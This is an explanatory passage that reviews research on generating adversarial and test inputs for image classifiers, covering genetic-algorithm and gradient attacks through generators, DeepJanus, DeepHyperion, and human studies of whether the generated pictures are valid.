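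A test image's correct label is more certain when the image is made from a real picture. *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm* (Wang, Enoch and Kim, 2022) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds the picture from it. The genetic algorithm makes small changes to a real picture's code. Once the classifier mislabels the result, the fitness function also penalises large changes to the code and to the picture. Wang and colleagues report success on all of the first 100 pictures in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

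One of the six MNIST digits that Wang and colleagues printed is invalid. The top of a 9 had disappeared, leaving something close to a 4, and they concede that it shouldn't count. The true success rate on MNIST is therefore below 100%, and a closer check might lower it further. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack also fooled the classifier on all 100 digits, using about a third as much perturbation.

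### Gradients through the generator

Nesmachnow and Toutouh argue that gradient methods often struggle to search a generator's codes. But a generator is a neural network, so a tester who has both it and the classifier can pass the gradient of the loss back through the classifier to the picture, and then through the generator to the code.

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generators that edit photographs of faces to fool a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. A number controls each editable attribute, such as age or glasses, and the attack used gradients to adjust these numbers. On 500 test photographs, they compared the attack with trying ten random settings and keeping the one that was worst for the classifier.

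| Generator and attributes | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network: glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network: age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network: age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| AttGAN: five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN: six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With the Fader Networks, the gradient attack was far more effective than random settings. With AttGAN and five attributes, random settings fooled the classifier much more often than the gradient attack did, so the attack was missing errors.

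The result for age looks suspicious for the opposite reason. There is only one number to choose, so ten random draws should find many of the errors that a gradient attack can find in the same range. A gap of 61 percentage points suggests that the gradient attack pushed the number to more extreme values. Some of the edited faces in the study have severe artefacts, and the accuracy figures do not consider whether people would accept the pictures. The AttGAN attributes also include a moustache, which could change the label people give.

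Joshi and colleagues say that their attack outperforms PGD, which left the classifier with 26.2% accuracy. They allowed PGD to change each pixel value by up to 1.74, probably on a scale from −1 to 1. With a limit that large, a working attack should have reduced accuracy to zero, as Carlini and Wagner's did in the same test. A poor run of PGD therefore explains the difference better than the strength of attribute changes does.

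Restricting the search to realistic pictures thus doesn't rule out gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh used published networks for both the generator and the classifier, so they could have run PGD on the codes from many random starting points and compared the results. A genetic algorithm may still be more practical with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. A gradient attack works back through all of these steps, which can take a lot of memory, whereas a genetic algorithm only runs them forwards.

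### Pairs of inputs and maps of features

Most attacks in earlier sections try to fool the classifier on as many pictures as possible or with as small a change as possible. Someone who wants to repair a classifier also needs to know what kinds of input it gets wrong. The smallest perturbation doesn't show this, because it only measures how close the nearest error is. Suppose one search finds 1,000 misread fives that all slant left, while another finds ten, some slanted, some with thick strokes and some with a gap. The second search is more useful for choosing new training pictures, even if its changes are larger.

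Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built DeepJanus, a tool that looks for varied errors. It converts a handwritten digit into Bézier curves, mutates the digit by moving one of the points that define them, and then uses a drawing program to turn the curves back into a 28-by-28-pixel image. The strokes stay smooth, so digits with small changes still look like handwriting.

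Each candidate in DeepJanus is a pair of similar digits, and the goal is for the classifier to get exactly one of them right. The tool computes a margin like Square Attack's for each digit and multiplies the two, and the search tries to lower this product. A pair with margins of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.12. If mutation changes the second margin to −0.1, the product becomes negative, which means that the classifier misreads only the second digit. Two misread digits, with margins of −0.3 and −0.2, give a positive product, so they don't count.

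A second fitness function rewards pairs whose members are close to each other but far from the pairs already found. DeepJanus archives its results, and when a new pair is too close to an archived one, it keeps only the pair with the more similar members. It also replaces some of the worst candidates with new ones, giving priority to starting digits that have not yet led to an error. VrdAttack spreads its search over weak pixels for much the same reason, but DeepJanus measures the difference between whole pictures.

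Riccio and Tonella applied the tool to two digit classifiers, one with 99.11% accuracy and a poorly trained one with 84.34%. They asked 20 people to read 180 of the misclassified digits. The better classifier's errors were harder to recognise and lay further from a standard printed digit. Counting errors without a human check can therefore hide differences between classifiers. For example, if a search finds 100 errors in each of two classifiers, and people accept 90 of the first classifier's but only 40 of the second's, the raw counts are equal even though the first has more than twice as many confirmed failures.

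For some inputs, a written rule can replace the human check. Riccio and Tonella also used DeepJanus to bend simulated roads until a self-driving car left its lane. American design guidelines set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at 15 mph, the car's speed, so a road with a tighter bend was not a valid test. For the well-trained car, almost all failures occurred on roads that broke such guidelines.

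*DeepHyperion* (2021), by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, searches more explicitly for varied inputs by filling in a grid. The tester chooses features of the input as the axes, such as how bold a digit is and how many breaks its strokes have. For each cell, the search tries to find the input that the classifier handles worst. It uses MAP-Elites, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but with a cell for each combination of feature values instead of one for each class.

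A map might show that a classifier fails on thin, broken digits but handles bold ones correctly. If 50 of 100 cells contain an error, the classifier doesn't necessarily fail on half of all digits, since some cells describe digits that people almost never write. The result also depends on the chosen features, so a grid of boldness and breaks would not separate errors caused by slant. An empty cell may mean that no such digit exists or that the search didn't reach it.

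### What 220 people accepted

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to check the output of DeepJanus and four other test generators in a later study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). DeepXplore changes brightness or adds patches, and DLFuzz adds noise. Sinvad changes the latent code of a generative network, while Feature Perturbations changes values inside one. Each tool produced 100 misclassified pictures for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All but DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet. The starting class was the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, and "pizza" for ImageNet.

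Two people looked at each picture and either named what it showed or rejected it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of pictures that people accepted as valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid pictures that still had the original label.

| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
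| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

A tester needs to know both how many generated images people recognise and how many of those keep their label. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those were still fives. Only about 8% of the images therefore met both conditions, so roughly 92 of every 100 apparent errors were not confirmed failures. On MNIST, almost all the digits produced by Sinvad and Feature Perturbations were readable, but little more than half had kept their label.

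If the same held for Nesmachnow and Toutouh's digits, their 35% would fall to about 20%. This estimate is rough because their generator receives the requested class along with the code, which may help preserve the label, while their preference for ambiguous pictures may make it harder to preserve.

The percentages exclude pictures on which the two people disagreed about validity. These made up between 24% and 32% of the SVHN pictures, depending on the tool, and half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, so its 60% figure is based on only ten pictures. Pictures that people disagree about are presumably poor tests too, and counting them as invalid would lower most of the percentages.

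A picture can be valid without being realistic. In 2020, Riccio and Tonella criticised DLFuzz for producing less realistic digits than DeepJanus. In the later study, people read DLFuzz's digits at least as reliably as DeepJanus's, because background noise doesn't keep people from recognising a digit. Someone testing how a classifier performs on ordinary handwriting may still prefer DeepJanus, since handwritten digits rarely contain such noise.

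Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that check validity automatically. Each uses a type of autoencoder trained to rebuild the classifier's training pictures, and rejects any picture that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. Their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. On ImageNet, they accepted every picture, including the Sinvad pictures that people rejected. On MNIST, they rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's digits, mostly because the background was no longer black, though people could read nearly all of the rejected digits. Neither program checks whether the label has changed.

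People can't inspect four million pictures, but a sample is enough to estimate how many are valid. If they accept 80% of 400 randomly chosen misclassified pictures, the margin of error is about four percentage points. This assumes that the 400 are independent, but pictures from one run of a genetic algorithm are not, because many share ancestors. A tester should therefore spread the sample over many runs, or group similar pictures first and check some from each group.
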